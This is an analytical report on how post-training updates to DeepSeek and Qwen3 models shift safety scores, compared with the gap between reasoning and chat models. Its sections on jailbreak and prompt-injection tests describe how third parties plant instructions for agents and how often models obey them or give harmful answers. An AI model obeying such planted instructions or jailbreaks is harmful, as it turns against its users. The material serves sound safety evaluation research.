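# Safety changes from post-training updates compared with the gap between reasoning and chat models

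## What is being compared, and why does the comparison need a baseline?

Developers now offer many large language models in two kinds. Chat models answer a request straight away, while reasoning models first write out their reasoning, often at length. Researchers have often found reasoning models less safe than chat models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a lower safety rate than the ordinary Llama-3.3.

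Developers also re-release both kinds of model after further training, and their safety scores change then too. This report compares the size of those changes with the gap between the two kinds. If factors unrelated to reasoning can shift a chat model's rate of harmful answers by ten percentage points between two releases, then a ten-point gap between a chat model and a reasoning model is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The best material for this comparison comes from 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Alibaba released the "2507" versions of its Qwen3 models.

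### From one base model to two products

A base model is a network that has been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason. It continues a passage plausibly but does not necessarily answer a question. Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the usual order. The network first learns by imitation, from pairs of requests and good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the network produces its own answers, a rule or a second network scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add preference training, in which the network learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

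Training on examples of direct answers produces a chat model. The same methods produce a reasoning model when the examples and rewards are different. The simplest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no imitation stage. For each question, they sampled 16 answers, rewarded correct results in the required format, and adjusted the weights towards answers that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's written reasoning grew longer without any human examples to imitate. The reward had no safety term. The finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained in four stages: imitation of thousands of examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation that mixed reasoning with ordinary tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded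 helpful and harmless answers.

A hybrid model combines a reasoning model and a chat model in one set of weights. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba took a model that already reasoned and trained it further on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, so that the user can pick the mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that switching reasoning off places an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer, and the model has learned to reply directly after it.

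*Safety Tax* (2025) uses "base model" to mean the instruction-trained chat model from which reasoning training started. In the stricter sense, a base model has had no post-training. The difference matters because a reasoning model built on a chat model has already had safety training.

### A natural experiment, with a flaw

Two models built on the same base share their architecture, size and pre-training text, so any difference in their safety scores must come from post-training. If only one of them reasons, the pair looks like a natural experiment on reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applies this logic by using instruction-trained models as the reference for measuring the changes that reasoning post-training brings. Hybrid models seem to offer an even better comparison because the weights stay fixed while the mode changes, and *SafeRBench* (2025) describes switching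 Qwen3 between its reasoning and non-reasoning modes as a controlled comparison.

The comparison is difficult because post-training changes several things at once. The Olmo 3 models show this most clearly, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, post-trained one base model into a "Think" model and an "Instruct" model, using separate datasets for imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. The Instruct data favoured short answers and calls to outside software, while the Think data favoured long worked solutions. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested both models and concluded that the difference between them does not isolate reasoning. The two models also share some training. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026),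 the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started its imitation stage from the weights of a Think model that had finished its own, so the chat model had already been trained on reasoning examples.

Latif and colleagues also report that the finished Think model gave unsafe answers 5.6 percentage points more often than the finished Instruct model on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful requests. But the Instruct model's own rate had risen from 4.8% after imitation to 9.8% at the end of its training, an increase of 5.0 points (own arithmetic). Anyone who attributes the 5.6-point gap to reasoning therefore has to explain why a chat model's later training raised its unsafe rate by almost as much.

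Safety data can also change a model's safety score without changing whether it reasons. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares reasoning models that share a starting point but were trained on different safety examples, with 1,000 for one and 15,000 for another. All of them reason, but they differ in how often attacks succeed and how often they refuse harmless requests. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues trained a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Different choices about the scorer's data or the timing of these rewards could have changed DeepSeek-R1's safety score and left its reasoning much the same.

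Release dates also matter because developers revise their safety training as complaints and test results come in. A model released in June may therefore reflect lessons learned too late for a related model released in January. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports tests of three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025. All three had the same product name and used reasoning, but in two categories of extreme content the latest version attempted harmful persuasion about 50 points less often than earlier ones.

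A gap in safety scores between a chat model and a reasoning model needs a baseline, which is how much the score changes between releases of the same kind of model.

### Four scores and the differences between them

A checkpoint is one fixed set of model weights, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528. A model line is the series of checkpoints that a developer releases under one name. A post-training update is a new checkpoint in a line that keeps the previous checkpoint's base model but changes the post-training. Testing a chat model and a reasoning model, each before and after an update, gives four scores per safety test. C is the chat model's score and R is the reasoning model's.

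| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Update shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | C(old) | C(new) | C(new) − C(old) |
| Reasoning | R(old) | R(new) | R(new) − R(old) |
| Reasoning gap | R(old) − C(old) | R(new) − C(new) | Change in the gap |

The reasoning gap runs down a column: the reasoning model's score minus the chat model's, on the same test at the same release date. The update shift runs along a row: the new checkpoint's score minus the old one's, on the same test in the same mode. The bottom right cell holds the change in the gap, the gap after the update minus the gap before it. Rearranging its terms gives

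[R(new) − C(new)] − [R(old) − C(old)] = [R(new) − R(old)] − [C(new) − C(old)]

so the change in the gap equals the reasoning model's update shift minus the chat model's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old chat model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and the old reasoning model to 30%. After an update, the rates are 15% for the chat model and 20% for the reasoning model, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 5. That change of −15 points is the reasoning model's shift (−10) minus the chat model's (+5). The reasoning model's shift is half the size of the old gap but twice the size of the new one, so whether the shift is larger than the gap depends on which gap is used.

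The change in the gap doesn't measure how much an update shifted each model's score. If both invented models had improved by 8 points, the gap would have stayed at 20 even though the update changed every score.

A tester may also have only two of the four cells, and these may differ in both model type and version, such as an old chat model and a new reasoning model. Their difference, R(new) − C(old), is the old reasoning gap plus the reasoning model's update shift. In the first invented case, this difference is 10 points, which matches neither the old gap nor the new one.

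### What safety tests count

Most of the scores are harmful-response rates, which measure the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. A plain prompt makes the harmful request directly, while a jailbreak prompt rewords it to get past a model's refusals. *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) used 120 plain prompts, 20 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and misinformation, and 96 jailbreak prompts. A judge model (a language model that grades answers) scored each reply on whether it was a refusal and on how specific and convincing it was.

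Plain prompts and jailbreak prompts need separate scores because an average would hide changes in opposite directions. When the FlagEval team switched on reasoning in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's score rose from 18.3% to 32.5% on plain prompts but fell from 75.0% to 33.3% on jailbreak prompts. The reasoning gap was therefore +14.2 points on plain prompts and −41.7 points on jailbreak prompts (own arithmetic).

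Testers also define harmful answers differently. Some count every reply that is not a refusal, including useless ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that this overstated harmful success by two to three times in one set-up and by six to sixteen times in another. For reasoning models, testers must also decide which text to grade. Latif and colleagues count harmful final answers separately from responses with harm in either the answer or the written reasoning. The second count can only widen the reasoning gap, since chat models have no reasoning text to grade.

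Unfinished answers can also distort the comparison. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model in the same study, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts. Of those final answers, 18.3% were unsafe, which is 11.7% of all prompts if unfinished answers count as safe.

Other tests concern agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. In prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction where the agent will read it, for example on a web page, and the test counts how often the agent obeys it instead of its user. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) surveys agent tests, including OS-Harm, which scores computer-using agents on prompt injection, deliberate misuse and the model's own misbehaviour. A model that handles harmful questions well may still do badly on prompt injection,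 because the user's request is innocent and the agent has to notice whose instructions it is following.

Finally, some tests count refusals of harmless requests. These are needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-response rate but be useless. An update that makes a model more cautious can lower its harmful-response rate while also making it refuse more harmless requests, so a lower harmful-response rate alone is weak evidence that the model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Latif and colleagues name XSTest as an example and say that their own work still needs such a test.

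### Direction and size

A developer who wants to know whether an update made a model safer needs the sign of the shift, since a negative shift in the harmful-response rate is an improvement. Someone who wants to know whether a reasoning gap stands out from ordinary movement between releases needs the shift's absolute size, because a 12-point fall is as much a reason as a 12-point rise to doubt that a 12-point gap must come from reasoning.

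An average of signed changes can be small even when individual models change substantially, because increases and decreases cancel out. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports how attack success changed between generations in four model families: +8% for GPT, +10% for Claude, −7% for Pixtral and −5% for Qwen. The mean signed change is +1.5%, but the mean absolute change is 7.5% (own arithmetic), so a typical family changed more than the signed mean suggests. These generations may differ in their base models, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure the effect of post-training updates.

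Even the absolute size of a shift can miss changes on individual requests, because it compares totals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 harmful requests, an updated model refuses 10 that it used to answer and answers 10 that it used to refuse. The shift is zero. *RADE* (2026) defines a statistic that captures these changes, the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old. Here it would be 20%. For outcomes with only two values, it can never be smaller than the absolute shift. Calculating it requires the result for every prompt, which a table of published averages does not contain.

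## What did the DeepSeek and Qwen3 updates change, and what stayed the same?

The safety change between an old and a new checkpoint measures the effect of post-training only if both share a base model. DeepSeek told its Chinese-speaking users that V3-0324 and R1-0528 kept the December 2024 base model, but V3.1 has a new one. Alibaba's model cards for the Qwen3 2507 models don't name a base model, and some of the models' improvements are hard to explain by post-training alone.

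### The original DeepSeek pair

DeepSeek released V3, a chat model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, according to its *Change Log*. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek says it pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The company published the resulting weights as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

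DeepSeek V3 and R1 both started from the V3-Base weights. The OSAI Index, which grades AI models on openness, lists V3-Base as R1's base. Sebastian Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* explains that V3 and R1 share an architecture and differ in their training recipe.

V3 had already learned from a reasoning model, though. According to its technical report, DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write some of the examples that V3 imitated in post-training. The gap between V3 and R1 is therefore between a model with some indirect reasoning training and one with much more reasoning training.

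R1 is the only release compared here whose safety training the developer has described in any detail. Guo and colleagues report using a safety scorer and, late in training, preference-based rewards. But the OSAI Index found no documentation of R1's post-training data, and nothing about risks or limitations in its model card, the summary page published with the weights. Without the post-training data, nobody outside DeepSeek can check whether later checkpoints reused, replaced or dropped R1's safety examples.

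### V3-0324 kept the base and borrowed from R1

DeepSeek replaced V3 with V3-0324 on 24 March 2025, with very little explanation in English. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the README published with the weights was empty. A day later, TechNode's *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters, open-source shift* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had not released a system card, the document that usually describes a model's tests and risks. In its English release note, DeepSeek (2025) lists better reasoning, web development and tool use, but gives no information about the base model, the post-training or safety.

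DeepSeek's Chinese notice was more informative. According to a copy on the Chinese technology blog 苏米客 (Sumike), V3-0324 uses the same base as V3 and differs only in post-training. The open weights have a context length of 128,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can process at once. This is a third party's copy, but DeepSeek made the same claim in almost the same words when it announced R1-0528 two months later.

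TechNode reports 685 billion parameters for V3-0324 and 671 billion for V3, but the difference probably comes from different ways of counting. A real difference in size would seem to contradict the notice, since a larger network could not have the same base weights. ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, also lists 685 billion parameters for R1-0528, of which 14 billion belong to an extra module for predicting several tokens ahead. Without that module, the count is 671 billion (own arithmetic), the same as for V3.

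In a user's copy of the V3-0324 model card, DeepSeek says the model has the same structure as V3. This is weaker evidence than the Chinese notice because two networks can have the same structure and completely different weights.

In the Chinese notice, DeepSeek writes that V3-0324 borrowed reinforcement learning techniques from R1's training, which greatly improved its results on reasoning tasks. In its change log, DeepSeek also says that it aligned the model's Chinese writing with R1's style. This matters for the reasoning gap because V3-0324 is still a chat model, but its training moved towards R1's.

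On the AIME mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.6% and V3-0324 scored 59.4%, while DeepSeek gives R1's score on the 2024 competition as 79.8%. The update therefore closed about half of the gap between the chat model and the reasoning model on this test (own arithmetic). Mathematics scores do not measure safety, but these show that the chat model was moving closer to the reasoning model it is compared with. If the safety gap between reasoning and chat models shrank after March 2025, R1's successor may have become safer, or the chat model may have picked up some of the weaknesses of reasoning models.

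### R1-0528 kept the base and reasoned for longer

DeepSeek upgraded R1 on 28 May 2025. In its English note, DeepSeek (2025) again does not mention the base model or safety training. Its closest claim to one about safety is that the new version hallucinates less, meaning it states fewer falsehoods, but a model can become more accurate without refusing more harmful requests.

Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) relays DeepSeek's announcement that R1-0528 still uses the V3 Base of December 2024, with more computing power spent on post-training. ModelScope reports the same and adds that users who run R1 on their own machines need to replace only the checkpoint and one configuration file. R1-0528 and V3-0324 were therefore developed separately from the same base, as V3 and R1 were, even though R1-0528 came out later.

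"The same base" could mean that DeepSeek continued training R1, or that it went back to V3-Base and repeated the post-training with new data. Both would count as a post-training update, but continued training would start from a model that already had R1's safety training, while a fresh start would include only the safety training DeepSeek chose to repeat. The newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed, so we can't tell from the notices which happened.

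The update also changed how much the model reasons. ModelScope reports that R1 used an average of 12,000 tokens per AIME question and R1-0528 used 23,000, while accuracy on the 2025 competition rose from 70% to 87.5%. A shift in R1's safety score between January and May could come from different safety data, longer reasoning or both. Comparing releases of a reasoning model is still useful for measuring how much scores move between them, but it does not hold reasoning constant.

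The later pair is also less closely matched than the earlier one because its releases were further apart. R1 came out 25 days after V3, while R1-0528 came out 65 days after V3-0324 (own arithmetic), which gave DeepSeek 40 more days to revise its training.

DeepSeek released a smaller model on the same day with a confusingly similar name, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made it by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on reasoning generated by R1-0528. It has a different base from R1-0528 and is not a checkpoint in the R1 line.

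### V3.1 had a new base

DeepSeek-V3.1, released on 21 August 2025, differs in that it has a new base model. According to the model card, DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by training the original V3 base on additional long documents in two phases, with 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000. In the release note, DeepSeek (2025) calls this 840 billion tokens of "continued pretraining".

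The extra text amounts to about 5.7% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained the original base (own arithmetic). DeepSeek says it extended the original recipe's two phases 10-fold and 3.3-fold, which implies that each originally used about 63 billion tokens (own arithmetic). The purpose was better handling of long texts, and nothing in the card suggests that DeepSeek chose the documents with safety in mind. The new base may have had little effect on how the model responds to harmful requests, but no published test separates that effect from the effect of the new post-training. V3.1 therefore does not qualify as a post-training update, and its scores are not clean evidence of how much such an update changes safety.

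V3.1 is a hybrid model that replaces both V3-0324 and R1-0528. DeepSeek also changed the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and the template that marks the start of an answer. V3.1's chat mode therefore differs from V3-0324 in its base model, its post-training and the merging of two models into one. The model card includes benchmark results for knowledge, mathematics, coding and web search, but none for safety.

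V3.1 is a hybrid, so it is more useful for measuring the reasoning gap at a single date. On 22 September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus, which it describes as a fix for problems users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek does not mention the base model or safety in the log entry.

These releases make safety studies easy to misread. DeepSeek's paid service offered its models under two fixed names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", and the company changed the model behind each name at every release. Each name stood for seven different models between its first use for V3 or R1 and April 2026 (own count from the change log). A study that tested "deepseek-chat" without giving the date could have tested V3, V3-0324 or any of the later ones. Two studies that disagree about "DeepSeek's chat model" may therefore both be right, because they may have tested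 different models.

### The Qwen3 2507 models have no documented base

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B, a hybrid model, on 29 April 2025. It has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The Qwen3 technical report describes pre-training on 36 trillion tokens, followed by four stages of post-training: imitation of long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a stage that added the chat mode, and reinforcement learning on a wide range of general tasks. The report says Alibaba labelled the pre-training text for safety, among other properties, but it includes no safety tests of the finished models.

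Alibaba replaced the hybrid with two models in July. It released the chat model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, on 21 July and the reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, on 25 July. In the following weeks, it split two smaller Qwen3 models in the same way. The Instruct model's card presents it as an update of the hybrid's chat mode, and the Thinking model's card describes three months of further work on the hybrid's reasoning. Neither card names the base model. Both list the training stages as "Pretraining & Post-training", but so does the April model's card, so this does not show whether Alibaba repeated or extended the pre-training.

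The new models have the same number of parameters and layers as the old one, as expected if they shared a base. But as with V3-0324, having the same structure does not prove that the weights have a common origin, and two other facts suggest that Alibaba did more than post-training.

The context length rose from 32,768 tokens to 262,144 without special extension methods, an eightfold increase (own arithmetic). Developers usually achieve this by training on long documents, which DeepSeek counted as pre-training when it made V3.1. Alibaba also reports a rise on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 12.2% for the hybrid's chat mode to 54.3% for Instruct-2507. Post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows, so a gain of 42 points (own arithmetic) is surprising for a model with an unchanged base. Alibaba might have included a lot of factual material in post-training,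 or the test questions might have leaked into the training data, but more pre-training seems at least as likely.

Researchers could normally look for evidence that the base had changed by measuring how far each model's weights have moved from the base weights. They cannot do this for the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters, because Alibaba published base weights for several smaller Qwen3 models but not for that one. The 2507 releases are therefore most safely described as updates of the same model line whose base may or may not have changed. Comparing them with the earlier releases still shows how much safety scores changed, but post-training may not account for all of that change.

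Like the V3-0324 update, the 2507 update also made the chat model better at tasks for which people use reasoning models. The 2507 chat model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 24.7% to 70.3%, according to its model card. It has no reasoning mode, so it can reach that score only by working through the problems in its answers. Calling these models "chat" models therefore hides some of what the updates changed.

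### Why the two developers moved in opposite directions

Alibaba said it abandoned the hybrid to improve quality. When it announced Instruct-2507, its Qwen team wrote that "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" after talking to users, and that training the two kinds of model separately would give the best results. There were already signs of a problem in the technical report. When Alibaba's researchers tested a smaller Qwen3 model after each post-training stage, its reasoning mode became slightly less accurate on difficult mathematics and coding problems once they had added the chat mode and the general training. They accepted this loss in April in return for a more versatile model.

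A month later, DeepSeek did the opposite and combined both modes in one model. In an email to developers, *Important Update* (2025), it described the change as an improvement and announced that it was retiring the older models. DeepSeek did not explain why it preferred one model to two. Lower running costs are a plausible motive, since a hybrid leaves only one set of weights to maintain.

DeepSeek's own results show little sign of the loss that Alibaba found. V3.1's reasoning mode scored 88.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.5% for R1-0528. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 80.1%, compared with 81.0% for R1-0528. But V3.1 also had more pre-training, which could have hidden a loss from merging the modes.

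The updates changed what the reasoning gap measures in the safety comparison. Before July 2025, the gap for Qwen3-235B-A22B was the difference between two modes of one checkpoint. Since then, it has been the difference between two checkpoints with separate post-training, which may have received different safety data. A wider Qwen3 gap after the update could therefore come from the separate post-training, even if reasoning had exactly the same effect on safety as before. DeepSeek's gap changed in the opposite direction in August, from a difference between two checkpoints to a difference between two modes of one checkpoint.

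Alibaba and DeepSeek both released hybrid models in 2026. Alibaba returned to the design in February with Qwen3.5, which reasons by default but lets the user turn reasoning off. DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April, each with a chat mode and a reasoning mode, and introduced three levels of reasoning effort in August. The 31 July update to V4-Flash is the clearest example of a post-training update in either line, because DeepSeek's change log states that the model kept its architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained".

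The log's only entry about safety is from November 2026, when DeepSeek gave developers an optional filter that flags risky content in the model's input and output text. The filter doesn't change the model's weights. Turning it on could change the results of tests run through DeepSeek's service, so studies of the service and studies of the downloaded weights may no longer measure the same thing.

In the table below, "not stated" means the information is not in the developer's model cards or release notes, and "starting point" marks the first release in each family.

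| Release | Mode | Base documented as unchanged? | Safety changes disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 December 2024) | Chat | Starting point | Starting point |
| DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025) | Reasoning | Yes, V3-Base | Yes, safety rewards in the last training stage |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (24 March 2025) | Chat | Yes, in the Chinese notice | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | Reasoning | Yes, in the Chinese announcement | No, only fewer hallucinations |
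| DeepSeek-V3.1 (21 August 2025) | Hybrid | No, 840 billion more tokens of pre-training | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (29 April 2025) | Hybrid | Starting point | Starting point |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 (21 July 2025) | Chat | Not stated | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 (25 July 2025) | Reasoning | Not stated | No |

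## How large was the safety gap between reasoning and chat models before the updates?

On plain harmful prompts, the original DeepSeek-R1 usually gave harmful answers more often than the original V3. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test, and R1 was safer on some tests. In the most detailed set of measurements, the original Qwen3 models were consistently less safe with reasoning switched on, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

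### V3 and R1 on plain harmful prompts

The largest gap on plain prompts comes from CNSafe, a set of 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran it in Chinese and English. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses, and people checked a sample of them.

In Ying and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate across both languages and the four risk categories they graded was 11.1% for V3 and 42.3% for R1 (own arithmetic), almost four times as high. The difference is 31.25 percentage points, the figure they give in the body of the paper. Their introduction says R1's rate was 30.4% higher, which their published rates show means percentage points rather than a relative increase.

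This average combines very different gaps in Chinese and English. In Chinese, V3 gave harmful answers to 9.3% of the prompts and R1 to 22.5%, a gap of 13.2 points. In English, the rates were 12.9% and 62.2%, a gap of 49.3 points (own arithmetic). V3 was almost as safe in English as in Chinese, while R1 was far less safe in English. Reasoning alone doesn't explain why the gap is nearly four times as large in English. R1's safety training may have covered Chinese better than English, but DeepSeek hasn't published the data that would show this.

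Ying and colleagues attribute the gap to R1's visible reasoning, but their results for other Chinese models suggest some caution. On the Chinese version of CNSafe, the average rate for chat models ranged from 3.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max to 18.9% for ByteDance's Doubao (own arithmetic). That 15.3-point difference is larger than the one between V3 and R1 in Chinese. It shows how far safety can vary among models that don't reason, though it isn't an update shift, because the two models come from different developers and don't share a base model.

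The gap was smaller on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested V3 and R1 on 200 HarmBench prompts and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the answers. V3 gave harmful answers to 18.0% of the prompts and R1 to 30.0%, a gap of 12 percentage points (own arithmetic).

Half of that gap comes from one small category, requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where V3's rate of harmful answers was 3.6% and R1's was 46.4%. These percentages fit 1 and 13 harmful answers to 28 prompts, a difference of 12, while the overall gap is 24 answers (own arithmetic). Without this category, the gap would be 7 points. The two models had the same rate on harassment. On cybercrime, V3 already answered 35.0% of requests harmfully, and R1's rate was only 7.5 points higher.

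Marjanović and colleagues say the result is unsurprising because R1 had not received extensive safety training. Ying and colleagues give a different explanation.

DeepSeek also tested both models itself, using 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with GPT-4o as the judge. V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions and R1 to 25.2%, a gap of 7.6 points (own arithmetic). The gap again varied by topic, with R1 15 points worse on questions about harming people but slightly better on discrimination, where 19.7% of its answers were unsafe compared with 20.3% of V3's.

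In DeepSeek's HarmBench results, the gap between R1 and V3 depended heavily on whether the judge read R1's reasoning. V3 had an unsafe rate of 33%. R1's was 42% with its reasoning hidden and 65% with it included, so the gap was either 9 or 32 points (own arithmetic). DeepSeek found that R1 did especially badly on copyright, for example by writing out song lyrics on request. Marjanović and colleagues left copyright out of their test, which may be one reason both models had lower unsafe rates in it.

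On the five other public benchmarks that DeepSeek reports, R1 and V3 scored within 3 points of each other. Both scored above 93% for safety on all five, so those tests had little room to show a gap.

DeepSeek doesn't specify which version of V3 it tested. It collected some of the benchmark scores in April 2025, after V3-0324 had replaced V3. Some of the gaps it reports could therefore be between R1 and the updated chat model, in which case they would reflect both the difference between reasoning and chat models and the effect of the update.

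### Plain prompts on which R1 was safer

R1 was safer than V3 on the largest set of plain prompts. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports results on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, with GPT-4o as the judge. V3 gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the prompts and R1 to 48.4%, a gap of −12.8 points (own arithmetic). Grading R1's written reasoning instead of its answers raises its unsafe rate to 51.5%, still below V3's.

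The transcripts suggest that R1's advantage comes from checking requests for harm as it reasons. R1 usually refused when its reasoning identified a safety concern and concluded that the request was unsafe, and it answered when its reasoning identified no concern. Reasoning can therefore give a model an extra chance to catch a harmful request, provided that it has been trained to look for one. The advantage doesn't seem to come from refusing everything that looks risky, since R1 fully or partly refused 4% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 2% for V3.

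Two unsafe answers can also differ in how much they would help someone cause harm. On AIR-Bench prompts that both models answered unsafely, R1's answers scored higher for helpfulness. In a phishing test, both models attacked the simulated victim in every conversation, so the reasoning gap in the harmful-response rate was zero, but R1 scored 3.78 out of 5 for persuasiveness and V3 scored 2.58.

Results in Chinese are mixed too. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used CHiSafetyBench, which follows the same government standard as CNSafe. The benchmark combines multiple-choice questions about which content is risky with open questions that a model should refuse. R1 answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than V3 (71.4% compared with 84.2%), but it refused more of the open questions (67.6% compared with 59.8%) and gave no harmful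 answers to them. V3's harmful-response rate on the open questions was 0.43%, or about two answers (own arithmetic).

The multiple-choice result may overstate R1's weakness. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, R1 replied with a political statement instead of choosing an option, and they call this response safe. Such a reply would presumably lower R1's accuracy without doing any harm.

On Chinese prompts alone, R1's rate is 13 points above V3's on CNSafe but 0.4 points below it on CHiSafetyBench. The two tests cover the same broad risks, yet V3's rate is about 9% on one and almost zero on the other. Much of that difference must come from the choice of questions or the threshold for calling an answer harmful, and either could also change the gap between R1 and V3.

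### Jailbreak prompts

Results for jailbreak prompts vary even more. DeepSeek found the largest gap in any of these tests when it reworded its own questions as jailbreak prompts. V3's unsafe rate was 36.4% and R1's was 85.9%, a gap of 49.5 points (own arithmetic). Marjanović and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded 66.0% of the time against V3 and 72.5% against R1, a gap of only 6.5 points (own arithmetic).

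Two other studies found the opposite gap, with jailbreak prompts succeeding more often against V3 than against R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports that 810 WildGuard jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.6% of the time against V3 and 73.9% against R1, a gap of −10.6 points (own arithmetic). On the 1,000-prompt jailbreak version of CNSafe, Ying and colleagues found success rates of 95% to 100% against V3 in many categories. Rates against R1 were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. The gap therefore changed sign between the plain and jailbreak versions of CNSafe, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in FlagEval's tests.

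Part of the explanation may be that V3 had little room to get worse. If the chat model already gives harmful answers to nearly every prompt, the reasoning model can only match it or do better. DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts succeeded against V3 only about a third of the time, which left room for a large positive gap. But this ceiling effect can't explain everything, because R1 resisted more of the WildGuard prompts than V3 did.

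Ying and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning increases risk even under jailbreak attacks. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, supports this, with the highest attack success rates of the five Chinese models they tested besides DeepSeek's. But the conclusion doesn't fit their results for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the only pair in the study that shares a base model.

These figures are for the models without outside protection. On its own service, DeepSeek adds a risk control system that has V3 review suspicious conversations and can withdraw them. With this system, R1's unsafe rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 85.9% to 4.3% and V3's fell from 36.4% to 2.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.5 percentage points to 2 (own arithmetic). On plain questions, the gap shrank from 7.6 points to 3.2.

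### Cyberattacks, code and prompt injection

R1 was less safe than V3 on most of the security tests in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The widest gap was on 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the programs a model writes. V3's unsafe rate was 17.8% and R1's was 50.4%, a gap of 32.6 points (own arithmetic). In the social engineering category, where the aim is to manipulate people, R1's safety rate was more than 50 points below V3's.

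On 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, V3's unsafe rate was 85.4% and R1's was 92.6%, a gap of 7.2 points (own arithmetic). Prompt injection succeeded in 34.3% of 251 cases against V3 and 40.2% against R1, a gap of 6 points (own arithmetic). That gap came mainly from instructions placed directly in the user's input. When the instructions came from outside material, the injection success rate was 61.8% against V3 and 60.9% against R1.

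With the same pair of models and the same judge, the gap was −12.8 points on policy-based requests and +32.6 points on code. A developer who generalized from either result would get the direction of the other wrong.

### The original Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested four of the original Qwen3 hybrids in both modes. They used 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, 200 from HarmBench and 52 from AgentHarm, which was designed for agents but used here in ordinary chat. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 3 or more counted as harmful.

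The table shows the harmful-response rate with reasoning off, then on, with the gap in percentage points in brackets (own arithmetic).

| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4%, 22.9% (+7.6) | 13.5%, 22.6% (+9.1) | 25.0%, 30.8% (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8%, 15.7% (+6.0) | 14.5%, 19.0% (+4.5) | 23.1%, 26.9% (+3.8) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4%, 14.1% (+6.7) | 10.5%, 15.3% (+4.8) | 17.3%, 21.2% (+3.8) |
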